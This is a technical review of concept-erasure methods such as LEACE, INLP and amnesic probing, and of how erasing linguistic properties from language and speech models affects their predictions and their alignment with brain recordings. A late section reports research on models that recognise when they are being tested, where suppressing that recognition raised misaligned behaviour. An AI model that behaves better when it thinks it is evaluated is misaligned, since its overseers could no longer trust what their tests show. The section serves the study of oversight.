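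Removing the lexical feature reduced alignment the most, which the study interprets as evidence that concrete linguistic information contributes most to alignment. But that feature has 1,000 columns, and LEACE may remove one direction per column from the 4,096-dimensional activations. For each of the other features, it removes at most ten. Removing 1,000 random directions, preferably with matched variance, would help separate the effect of losing lexical information from the effect of removing so many directions. The erasure was effective, at least for linear probes. At layer 13, the correlation between predicted and actual parts of speech fell from 0.75 to 0.01.

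### Sound and meaning in speech models

Two studies of speech models reached different conclusions about whether anything in the models beyond sound information matches brain recordings. In the earlier one, *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2024) used brain recordings of six people who had read and listened to the same stories. They removed simple features, such as the number of letters, speech sounds and the movement of text on the screen, from the activations of three text models and two speech models, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper.

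Before the removal, text models predicted activity even in the early auditory cortex, although they had never processed sound. Simple textual features accounted for almost all of that match. The number of letters in a text correlates with the number of phonemes in its spoken version, so a text model can track the amount of sound without representing sound.

In the later language regions, text models kept most of their alignment after the removal, while speech models' alignment fell to chance. Removing one set of features, which describe how speech sounds are produced, reduced wav2vec 2.0's alignment in these regions by 80 to 100 per cent during listening. Longer stretches of audio, up to 64 seconds, didn't change the result. Oota and colleagues concluded that speech models lack the kind of meaning these regions process.

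The conclusion depends on the removed features containing only sound, and one of Oota and colleagues' results casts doubt on that. Removing diphones, which are pairs of adjacent speech sounds, lowered BERT's alignment in the later language regions by 20 to 40 per cent. BERT has no access to sound, so they suggest that diphones partly identify short words. Removing diphones from a speech model would then also remove some of what it encodes about those words, including any meaning.

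Shimizu and colleagues returned to the question with larger speech models and a different type of recording, taken from electrodes on or in the brains of nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. To measure meaning, they had GPT-4 answer 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, such as whether it involves personal values. They calculated how much of the neural response these answers explained beyond acoustic, phonetic and syntactic features, then how much of that extra part disappeared when they added a speech model to the regression. The part that disappears is variance that the speech model and the answers share and that the simpler features cannot explain.

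In part of Broca's area, a frontal region involved in language, the speech models accounted for about 40 per cent of the extra part. This share was larger in bigger models and in later layers. According to Shimizu and colleagues, the earlier study relied on intermediate layers of a small version of Whisper, where they also find very little. The earlier paper's title is therefore too general, but the paper's warning about simple features was sound. In Shimizu and colleagues' data, interpretable features shared more than 95 per cent of the neural variance explained by the earliest layers and more than 75 per cent of that explained by the last.

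### Concreteness and judgements of similarity

Residuals can also be compared with human judgements. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* tested whether people and language models organise nouns in similar ways because both distinguish concrete words, such as "table", from abstract ones, such as "justice". Forty participants saw German nouns three at a time and picked the one least like the other two. The 40 nouns form 9,880 possible triplets, and each participant judged 247. Two nouns counted as similar if people usually picked the third as the least similar.

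The study compared these judgements with word embeddings from five models using representational similarity analysis, which computes the rank correlation between the distances separating each pair of nouns in the judgements and in the embeddings. The correlation was 0.53 for word2vec and 0.51 for fastText, two older sets of fixed word vectors. It was 0.24 and 0.37 for the input embeddings of two sizes of BERT, and 0.14 for those of GPT-2.

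The study then removed concreteness from the embeddings of the 40 nouns, using a regression fitted on several hundred other nouns. Alignment fell by 20.6 per cent on average and by 26 per cent for word2vec. Removing word frequency, word length or spelling similarity never lowered it by more than 7.6 per cent.

The choice of nouns favoured this result. The nouns came from the group of related words in which concreteness varied most, and included eight very concrete and eight very abstract ones. Most were similar in length and spelling, so there was much less variation in those properties to remove. The study acknowledges that its stimuli may explain why length and spelling had so little effect.

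The identity for linear readers doesn't apply here either, because the cosine distances in this study have no adjustable weights. A regression can give a large weight to a small but useful coordinate and a weight near zero to a large, irrelevant one. With cosine distances, a property that shifts the embeddings a long way has more effect than one that shifts them slightly, even if a probe could decode both perfectly. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on how far concreteness shifts the embeddings.

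The study reports a larger and more consistent drop from removing concreteness than from removing imageability, or how easily a word calls up a mental picture, and concludes that concreteness plays the more critical role. This is puzzling because the two ratings had a correlation of 0.93 among the 40 nouns. If the relationship is the same in the nouns used for fitting, removing imageability should also remove about 86 per cent (0.93²) of the linear trace of concreteness, and the two drops should be similar. The ratings may be less closely related in the larger fitting set, or the tuned penalties may have differed. Either way, the two properties are too similar for a comparison on 40 nouns to settle which of them people and models share.

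### Words after the phonemes have gone

A sequence of phonemes usually identifies a word, so a probe that identifies words may rely only on phonemes. Huo and Dunbar therefore subtracted phonemes from the activations of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, then tested whether a linear probe could still identify the word, out of 8,217 in a set of audiobook recordings. Each activation covers about 20 milliseconds, a small part of most words.

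Words could still be identified from the activations after the removal. Before it, accuracy rose steeply through the layers and peaked at just over 90 per cent, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Removing single phonemes left this pattern intact, but removing triphones, which cover a phoneme and both its neighbours, reduced accuracy substantially in most layers. In the best layers, accuracy fell for words of three to six phonemes but stayed well above what simple guessing rules would achieve. Always guessing the most common word of the right length would be correct 14.9 per cent of the time for words of three phonemes and less than 1 per cent for longer ones. Guessing the most common word for each triphone would be correct 50.3 per cent of the time.

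The last comparison also helps show whether leakage could fully explain a probe's accuracy. Subtracting a vector chosen by the triphone could make the triphone easier to detect, and a probe might then predict the word from the triphone. Leaked triphone labels alone could not raise accuracy above 50.3 per cent, so a score well above that must depend on other information.

Some phoneme information remained because Huo and Dunbar had left single-phoneme words out of the regression. Phoneme accuracy was about 28 per cent in most middle layers, against 11.6 per cent for guessing. They argue that the leftover information doesn't explain their result, because phoneme accuracy was nearly flat across the middle layers while word accuracy varied. The low phoneme accuracy also supports them, since an unreliable guess at one phoneme does little to identify which of thousands of words contains it.

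The removal failed in some other layers. In HuBERT's last convolutional layer, which comes before the transformer, it made phonemes easier for a linear probe to identify, raising accuracy from 46 per cent on the original activations to 78 per cent on the residuals. The removal worked much less well when Huo and Dunbar did not standardise the activations first. Phoneme accuracy on the residuals then ranged from 53 per cent to 100 per cent, depending on the layer, with the maximum in the convolutional layer of both models.

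Huo and Dunbar think the probe exploited differences in the shape of each phoneme's distribution, but that is probably not the whole explanation. If every phoneme had exactly the same mean, a linear probe trained with a convex loss would gain nothing from differences in shape. Rescaling the coordinates also doesn't change which classes a linear probe can separate in principle. More likely, the excluded words and the ridge penalty left small differences between the means, and the scale of the coordinates affected how easily the probe learned them. Only the check with a new probe revealed the problem.

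Huo and Dunbar also tested whether removing phonemes could be useful for a task other than probing. They divided the speech into word-like pieces at sudden changes in the activations, then grouped similar pieces into clusters. In a good cluster, the pieces have similar phonetic transcriptions. Removing phonemes reduced the average mismatch between transcriptions within a cluster from 0.508 to 0.463, but removing triphones raised it to 0.556. They interpret the improvement as a sign that removing phonemes makes information about words more accessible. But the subtraction used the correct phoneme for every frame, and clustering is nonlinear, so leaked labels may have contributed to the improvement.

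It is still unclear what the surviving information consists of. Huo and Dunbar stopped at three phonemes, and they consider it plausible that the models combine sounds over a longer stretch, enough to identify a word without representing it as a unit. Their experiment rules out the explanation that the word probe relied only on a linear trace of the nearest sounds, but it doesn't show that HuBERT represents "cat" separately from its pronunciation.

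### Shared information and the network's own computation

None of these results depends on what the network does with the property. Replacing the weights in BERT's layers 10 to 12 with random ones would leave BERT unable to predict words, but it wouldn't change the drop that Oota and colleagues measured at layer 9. The drop therefore can't be evidence that those layers use tense or subject number.

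Shimizu and colleagues note the same limit in their own findings. They write that shared variance doesn't show that a model computes a feature or that the brain represents it in the same form, and that testing such claims would require interventions on the model. The drop from residualisation estimates this shared variance, so subtracting a property from the activations doesn't make the evidence about the network any more causal.

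*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) intervenes by disrupting selected groups of a model's parameters and testing whether its activations still predict brain responses. This can show that the match to the brain depends on particular parts of the model. The study does not infer that the cortex runs the same algorithm as a transformer. Because its outcome measure is a regression onto brain recordings, it identifies the parameters needed for the match to the brain, which may not be the ones needed to predict the next word.

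## Running the network on erased activations

Unlike a regression onto brain recordings, amnesic probing involves the network's own later layers. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run labelled text through the network and save the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Fit an eraser for the property on these activations.
3. Run the network on new text up to the same layer, apply the eraser to each activation, and let the remaining layers finish the computation with their weights unchanged.
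4. Compare the output with that of the unedited network.
5. Repeat with a control, such as removing equally many random directions.

The experiments on BERT below use projections, which, unlike residualisation, need no labels in step 3.

Accuracy is the usual measure of the output. A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the probabilities the network gives to all candidate words before and after the edit. It is zero if no probability changes and positive otherwise, even if the top-ranked word stays the same.

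### Six properties in BERT

Elazar and colleagues erased six properties from BERT's final layer, so the only step after the edit was scoring candidate words. The properties were dependency labels (a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object), coarse parts of speech (12 classes), fine parts of speech (45 classes), named entities (whether a word belongs to the name of a person, place and so on), phrase starts, and phrase ends. They used INLP, fitted on 100,000 words, and stopped once a new probe scored within a point of always guessing the most common class.

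In the first version of the experiment, no words were hidden, so BERT could see the word it had to predict and was right 94 per cent of the time.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
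| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Coarse part of speech gives the clearest positive result. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by between 4 and 5. The KL divergence was 3.21 after removing part of speech and 0.36 after removing random directions. The experiment is close to useless for dependency labels, because INLP removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions also left BERT hardly able to predict anything.

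Probes predicted phrase boundaries about 25 points more accurately than guessing, yet erasing this information slightly raised BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT processes the information earlier and no longer uses it in the final layer.

Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it hurt performance (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six properties a rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.9 to be significant. Loss is much more closely related to the number of directions removed, and ranking the properties by either one gives exactly the same order. Elazar and colleagues are aware of this difficulty and decline to rank the properties by importance.

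BERT was trained to predict hidden words, and it can mostly copy a visible one, so a second version of the experiment masked each word to be predicted. Accuracy was 57.0 per cent before anything was removed. It fell to 33.3 per cent after removing coarse part of speech, compared with 54.6 per cent after removing random directions. Removing phrase boundaries now lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.8 points for starts and 1.5 for ends, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions.

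The losses varied widely by part of speech. Erasing coarse part of speech cut BERT's accuracy on masked conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent and on determiners (words such as "the" and "a") from 82 to 17 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 per cent. BERT often predicted content words in place of grammatical ones, such as "rotate" for "and", "say" for "of" and "final" for "a". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, an automatic tagger classed 200 of BERT's predictions as nouns or verbs before the erasure and 3,982 after it.

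Elazar and colleagues also erased one distinction at a time, using 60 rounds of INLP for each. Erasing the distinction between determiners and everything else lowered performance by 5.9 points. Doing the same for nouns lowered it by 1.2 points, barely more than the drop of up to 0.9 points from erasing random directions. An average over all words can therefore hide a strong dependence in a few small word classes.

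### Properties that return in later layers

When the edit is made earlier in the network, later layers can rebuild what it removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with no words masked, probes on later layers recovered most of it. Erasing it in the upper layers had a more lasting effect, and later probes scored 17 to 46 points lower.

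With masked words the pattern was reversed. After erasure at layer 2, probes on later layers scored no higher than 42 per cent for coarse part of speech, where guessing gives 32 per cent. When the property was erased at a higher layer, the layers after it recovered more of it. Elazar and colleagues have no explanation for this and call for further research. They also report that probes on a later layer sometimes did better after the erasure than before it, and cite this as a reason to treat what INLP removes as only an approximation of the property.

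They also measured how much more erasure at each layer hurt word prediction than the random control did. For masked words, erasing coarse part of speech hurt most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, although probes could read it well only towards the last layers. For visible words, probes could read it with over 80 per cent accuracy at every layer, but the largest loss, 41 points, came at layer 11. The loss for named entities also peaked at that layer, at 31 points.

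This conflicts with an influential account of BERT as a pipeline that processes parts of speech in its early layers and more complex structure in later ones. The two results are not fully comparable, because that account was based on where probes could most easily extract each property, and it came from a larger version of BERT.

### How the eraser changes the answer

*LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on visible words, erasing at one layer at a time. Its own method removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360. With LEACE, accuracy changed only mildly until layer 8 and dropped most at layer 11. With INLP, it dropped most at layer 6. A researcher asking which layer uses part of speech most would therefore have got a different answer from each method, even with the same network and labels.

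The LEACE result is more credible, partly because LEACE is the better eraser and partly because the random control suits it better. That control removed 18 directions, which is about right for LEACE but far too few for INLP. The experiment did not measure how much damage removing 360 random directions would have done at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues used INLP but subtracted the effect of a control of the same nominal size as the erasure, and they also found the peak at layer 11. The shift from layer 6 to layer 11 may therefore reflect the damage from removing so many directions as much as it reflects part of speech.

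Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) give the most complete comparison in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They reran three of the six BERT experiments with INLP, mean projection and LEACE, using the same controls as the original study. Data for the other three properties was not available. The table gives word accuracy with no words masked, which was 94.1 per cent before any removal.

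| Removal | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Random, as many as INLP | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Random, as many as mean projection | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Random, as many as LEACE | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

Erasing dependency labels lowers performance by an estimated 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. Dependency labels look like the most important property under INLP, but with the other two erasers, removing fine part of speech lowers performance two to three times as much as removing dependency labels.

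Differences in leftover information cannot explain these gaps. New probes trained after each removal scored between 10 and 14 per cent on dependency labels, where always guessing the most common class gives 11 per cent. On coarse part of speech, probes recovered less after mean projection and LEACE than after INLP. All three erasers removed the linearly decodable information about equally well, so most of INLP's extra damage must come from the other information it removed.

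Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured that extra change directly, using the cosine similarity between the original and erased activations (1 means they point the same way). For dependency labels, the similarity was 0.31 after INLP, 0.83 after mean projection and 0.92 after LEACE.

The random control for INLP did more harm than INLP itself on two of the three properties, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link in those cases. The conclusion is right, but a fault in the control made INLP look worse by comparison than it was. For dependency labels, the control removed 779 random directions from activations that have only 768 dimensions. Random directions are almost always independent of one another, so removing that many erases the whole activation, and BERT has to give the same answer for every word. This is probably where the 4.7 per cent comes from,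 since the same figure (4.67 to two decimal places) appears in both studies' masked experiments wherever the control used more than 768 directions.

INLP's directions overlapped, so it removed fewer dimensions than the number of directions suggests. In the test data, the number of independent dimensions fell by 629, from 739 to 110. A random control that also removed 629 dimensions would have done less damage, and INLP might then have looked worse than random removal, as it did in the original study.

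The same problem explains most of why the original result for fine part of speech failed to reproduce. INLP stopped after 13 rounds for Elazar and colleagues and after 17 for Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, with each round counted as 45 directions. With the four extra rounds, the random control fell from 56.5 to 4.9 per cent. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the extra rounds to chance factors such as the probes' starting weights, so a rerun with another random seed could change the conclusion again.

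Mean projection and LEACE easily passed the random control. However, removing 41 random directions left a cosine similarity of 0.97, so the control changed the activations much less than either eraser. The selectivity control, which gives the labels back and retrains the output step, brought accuracy to between 96.6 and 96.8 per cent after mean projection or LEACE. After INLP, it brought accuracy to 87.1 per cent for dependency labels, 92.2 for fine part of speech and 96.6 for coarse part of speech. INLP clearly destroyed information that the labels could not replace, at least for dependency labels.

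With masked words, where copying is impossible, the effects of the gentler erasers remained. Accuracy started at 57.0 per cent in every case:

| Removal | Dependency labels | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 17.0% | 13.9% | 33.3% |
| Mean projection | 44.6% | 34.2% | 48.6% |
| LEACE | 48.2% | 37.6% | 50.4% |

Random removals matched to mean projection and LEACE left accuracy above 56.5 per cent. Erasing fine-grained part of speech with the mildest eraser lowered accuracy by 19 points, which is fairly good evidence that something closely tied to part of speech matters in BERT's final layer.

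As in the original study, performance fell most on function words such as determiners and conjunctions. The breakdown by word class seems to rest on very few words, since pronouns went from 100 to 50 per cent under all three erasers. The published figures come from single runs, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report similar results in the repeats they did. They recommend starting with mean projection, because it takes little compute, and adding LEACE if the controls raise doubts.

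### Erasing at every layer

If later layers can rebuild a property, erasing it at one layer may understate how much the network depends on it. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the property at every layer. According to the paper, INLP is too destructive for this because applying it at several layers reduces a language model's output to gibberish.

The erasers have to be fitted in order, from the first layer to the last:

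1. Fit LEACE on the activations at the first layer and apply it to them.
2. Run the erased activations through that layer to get the activations at the next one.
3. Fit a new eraser on these activations, apply it, and continue to the top.

Each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited network and switching them on together would be simpler, but the erasers in later layers may then remove the wrong direction.

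An invented example makes the problem concrete. Suppose that nouns and verbs differ at layer 2 by (3, 1) on average. Of this, (3, 0) comes up from the same word at layer 1, and (0, 1) comes through attention from neighbouring words, since "the" makes a noun more likely to follow. An orthogonal projection fitted on the unedited network removes the direction (3, 1). Once the first eraser has taken out the (3, 0), only (0, 1) arrives at layer 2, and the projection turns it into

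(0, 1) − 0.1 × (3, 1) = (−0.3, 0.9)

which is still 95 per cent as long. An eraser fitted after the first edit would have found the direction (0, 1) and removed it entirely.

Fitting in order requires extra computing resources. Storing every word's activations between layers took up to 500 gigabytes in the paper's experiments. Recomputing them from the start for each layer avoids the storage, but the amount of computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

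*LEACE* scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models from 2023, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. It used about four million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the erasers and about four million more to test them. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech labels. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. The last column gives the loss for a predictor that uses only how often each token occurs.

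| Model | No removal | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

For LLaMA 7B, the rise from 0.69 to 1.73 means the model gave each byte of the correct text roughly half the probability it had given before. Removing the same number of random directions as LEACE removed, redrawn for each batch of text, made no difference. The paper takes these results as strong evidence that such models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech.

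The comparison with SAL is a reason to be more cautious about the size of the effect. Given the same activations, SAL and LEACE remove the same directions and differ only in the form of the edit. Yet for LLaMA 7B, SAL raised the loss by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04. At least 1.5 of SAL's 2.55 bits therefore come from how the frozen layers responded to the form of the edit. The paper similarly concludes that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech.

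LEACE's own figure may be inflated too. In Pythia 12B, scrubbing with LEACE left the model with a loss of 3.20, worse than the 2.66 obtainable from token frequencies without any context. Pythia 160M and 6.9B also ended up above that level. Losing part-of-speech information should make a model worse at using context, but not worse than if it ignored context. Small distortions probably accumulated over dozens of layers until the activations no longer resembled those the upper layers were trained on. *LEACE* calls for further tests with much narrower properties, and with measures of whether behaviour changes in the expected way.

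### Removing the answer, or keeping nothing else

In word prediction, nobody knows in advance how much a property should matter. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) uses a task where theory makes this clearer. The network has to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single noun phrase. For example, "I ate an apple" implies "I ate some fruit", while "I ate no fruit" implies "I ate no apples". The right answer depends on two features. The first is whether the new phrase is more general than the original, more specific or unrelated, and the second is whether the context allows a phrase to be replaced with a more general one or a more specific one.

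The study applied INLP to the activation that feeds the classifier at the top of the network. In a version of RoBERTa that solved 79.8 per cent of the problems, erasing either feature or both changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. When the study erased the correct answer from the activation, the accuracy of linear probes for the answer fell from 78 to 41 per cent, but the network's accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

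The study rejects the usual inference that the network doesn't use the features that determine the answer, or even the answer itself. It suggests instead that INLP removed too few directions to affect the network's behaviour, because the properties had only two or three classes and the activations contained redundant copies of them. Redundancy doesn't fully explain the result, though, because any remaining copies that a linear probe could read should have kept the probes above chance.

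A more likely reason is that the classifier is not linear. The study discounts nonlinear traces because the final layer is linear, but RoBERTa's standard classifier has an extra layer with a nonlinear function, tanh, before its output, so it could pick up traces that linear probes miss. Jiang's Mamba network, described in an earlier section, still solved parity after INLP and may be a similar case.

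The results also varied widely between models. In another version of RoBERTa, erasing the answer did lower accuracy by 16.5 points, but erasing both features lowered it by only 1.7. In two weaker models based on BERT, erasing both features raised accuracy by 7 and 14 points.

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* then reversed the procedure with mnestic probing, which keeps only the directions that INLP's probes found and projects out everything else. The researcher starts with the directions from the first probe, adds those from each later probe in turn, and measures how quickly the network's accuracy recovers. This tests whether the directions are sufficient for the task, whereas amnesic probing tests whether they are necessary.

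Accuracy rose sharply with the first directions for the answer and for the combination of the two features, and almost as fast with those for the relation between the two phrases. With directions for the type of context, it did not rise much faster than with random directions, so that result is inconclusive. These results agree better with the theory of the task than the amnesic results do.

Random directions were inconsistent controls. Three of them sometimes matched the full network's accuracy and sometimes gave much lower accuracy. According to the study, a single random draw can make a relevant feature look irrelevant by luck. Many draws are needed, and even then accuracy will rise as directions are added, because the activation gets closer to the original. Only the difference between how quickly accuracy rises with chosen directions and with random ones is evidence about the property.

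### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

Developers of frontier models now run a related experiment because a model that can detect that it is being tested may behave better in the test than it would in use. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has looked for directions in the activations linked to recognising a test, suppressed them, and measured the model's behaviour again.

The first prominent case was Claude Sonnet 4.5, in autumn 2025. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes some directions as coming from sparse autoencoder features related to evaluation, and others from pairs of contrasting statements, such as that the following scenario is fictional or real. Steering against these directions made the model comment less often on being tested. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to 8 per cent, according to *Balancing rigor and utility*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

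Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* quotes the system card, the report published with the model, which describes "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior". The increases were mainly in following harmful instructions from the operator and helping with misuse. Anthropic used random vectors as a control to separate the effect of suppressing test recognition from that of disturbing the model.

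As with random projections, this control may be too easy to pass, because random vectors may disrupt the model far less than a vector built from real text. A replication by the UK AI Security Institute on GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, used a harder control by also building vectors from pairs of statements that had nothing to do with testing. gentic.news reported that these vectors changed behaviour about as much as the test-recognition vectors did. On GLM-5, then, a change in behaviour after steering was not evidence that recognising a test had been holding the model back. It is not known whether the same is true of Claude, and random vectors alone cannot rule it out.

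Steering also differs from erasure in that it typically adds or subtracts the same vector for every input. Suppose the average activations for tests and for ordinary use differ by d. Subtracting a vector v from both leaves that difference unchanged, so a newly trained probe at that layer would tell them apart as well as before. But the subtraction shifts all the activations relative to those the later layers normally receive. If v has the right direction and length, activations from tests land where those from ordinary use normally do, and those from ordinary use land somewhere beyond. The refit check therefore can't show whether the suppression worked, and researchers have to judge it from behaviour.

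Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, did this with a model whose behaviour they knew in advance. They trained it to add type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a program handles) to its Python code more often in tests than in ordinary use. Steering then made it write code in tests as it did in ordinary use. They built the steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not simply have encoded the habit of writing type hints. This is the best evidence that the method can work, although a deliberately trained coding habit may be easier to shift than a disposition that emerged by itself.

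Effects on ordinary models vary. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models towards and away from recognising a test, and found significant effects on safety behaviour that differed between models. Anthropic repeated its suppression experiment on Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessors did, and that its activations could largely distinguish tests from real use. It described the effects on behaviour so far as modest.

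## What a drop in performance, or no drop, shows about use

Erasing part of speech from BERT's final layer lowers its accuracy, while erasing phrase boundaries barely changes it. Each result has more than one possible explanation, so these results do not yet show that the layer uses part of speech or that it does not use phrase boundaries.

### What else can cause a drop

Performance may drop because the network uses something that accompanies the erased property, rather than the property itself. For example, the performance of Kumar and colleagues' contradiction classifier fell to chance when INLP removed negation, a feature the classifier could not have learned to use. More thorough erasers can make this problem worse. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), a more powerful edit may remove more of the property but also do more collateral damage, making it hard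 to tell which of the two changed the behaviour.

The edit may also produce activations that the later layers never receive in normal use. Normalisation can then make the edit harm performance, because most transformers rescale each activation to a standard length before using it. Suppose an eraser deletes the first coordinate of the activation (10, 1, 1). Its length falls from about 10.1 to 1.4, so after rescaling, the other two coordinates are about seven times as large as they would have been. The later layers then respond too strongly to two features that the eraser did not change. Erasing a random direction usually removes too little of the activation to have this effect, so a random control would not reveal it.

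A drop may also be unavoidable because the correct answer determines the label. Suppose a blank in a sentence can hold "the", "a", "run" or "walk", each equally often, and the activation always identifies the right word. If an eraser removes all information about whether the word is a determiner or a verb, the later layers can do no better than give each category a probability of one half, so the loss must rise by at least 1 bit. This would happen even in a network that stored the four words as arbitrary codes, without grammatical categories, because anything that identifies a word also identifies its part of speech.

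Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021), in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, turned this idea into a theorem. They define ρ as the share of a text's information that its labels carry:

ρ = H(labels) / H(text)

Here H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record something. According to the theorem, completely erasing the labels raises the loss by an amount that grows at least roughly in proportion to ρ. To test this, they estimated ρ by training small language models on the words and on the labels. They then used INLP to remove each set of labels from BERT's final layer and from word2vec, refitted the output layer and measured the rise in loss.

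| Labels removed | ρ | Rise in BERT's loss | Rise in word2vec's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.33 |
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.32 | 0.54 | 1.62 |
| Part of speech, 50 tags | 0.36 | 0.70 | 1.79 |
| Part of speech, 48 tags, another corpus | 0.42 | 0.87 | 2.04 |

The theorem doesn't cover these cases. It requires ρ to exceed 1 − σ, where σ is the information an activation carries about its own word, divided by the information in the whole sentence. With ρ at 0.42, σ would have to exceed 0.58, so a single word would have to account for more than half of the information in its sentence.

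The measurements still support the idea. In a further test, Nikoulina and colleagues repeatedly merged the two rarest part-of-speech tags, producing groupings with little linguistic meaning, such as "when" with "to". Removing groupings with a higher ρ still did more damage. The slope of damage against ρ changed at a ρ of about 0.4, where INLP began to need many more rounds, so some of the damage probably came from the number of directions removed.

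Nikoulina and colleagues take their results to support the view that good language models must rediscover linguistic structure. But the results also weaken the usual inference that a drop in performance shows the network uses the erased property, since erasing any labels that carry enough information about the words would cause a drop. A useful control would be to erase arbitrary groups of words with the same ρ as part of speech. The drop would point to grammar only if erasing part of speech did more damage than erasing these groups. The problem is smaller when the edited word is not the one the network has to predict, as when Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number at the noun and measured the choice of verb.

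### Dormant pathways

An edit can also change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so the paper calls it dormant, and x reaches the output only through h₃.

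They show that replacing the activation's value along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ has the same effect on the output as replacing h₃. Deleting either direction also has the same effect. Projecting out h₃ leaves (x, 0, 0), and the output falls from x to 0. Projecting out the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is 2 × (−x/2) + x, which is also 0. Because h₁ holds x, the projection puts −x/2 into h₂, which cancels the signal from h₃. A researcher who saw only the drop might conclude that the network used the direction between h₁ and h₂.

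Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. In their task, a sentence mentions Mary and John, then says John gave something to someone, and the model has to answer "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that swapping the activation's value along it between two inputs changes the output in a chosen way. They swapped values between sentences that mentioned the two names in opposite orders.

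They tried this in the MLP of layer 8, which processes each position separately, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that each swap removed. A figure above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average, and a negative figure means that its preference for the right name grew.

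| Part swapped | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. In the MLP, swapping the learned direction had a large effect, but swapping the whole activation that contains it had almost none. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a component that doesn't affect the MLP's output, just as h₁ doesn't affect the tiny network's output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect can't be evidence of something this MLP had learned.

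Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They consider such effects to be facts about how networks represent information, and they make three main objections:

- **The test also flags a genuine direction.** In the tiny network, removing the ignored part of h₃ leaves only 20 per cent of its effect, even though h₃ is the unit that carries the signal.
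- **The effect in GPT-2 is too weak.** Swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.
- **One experiment invites overfitting.** In a second task, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

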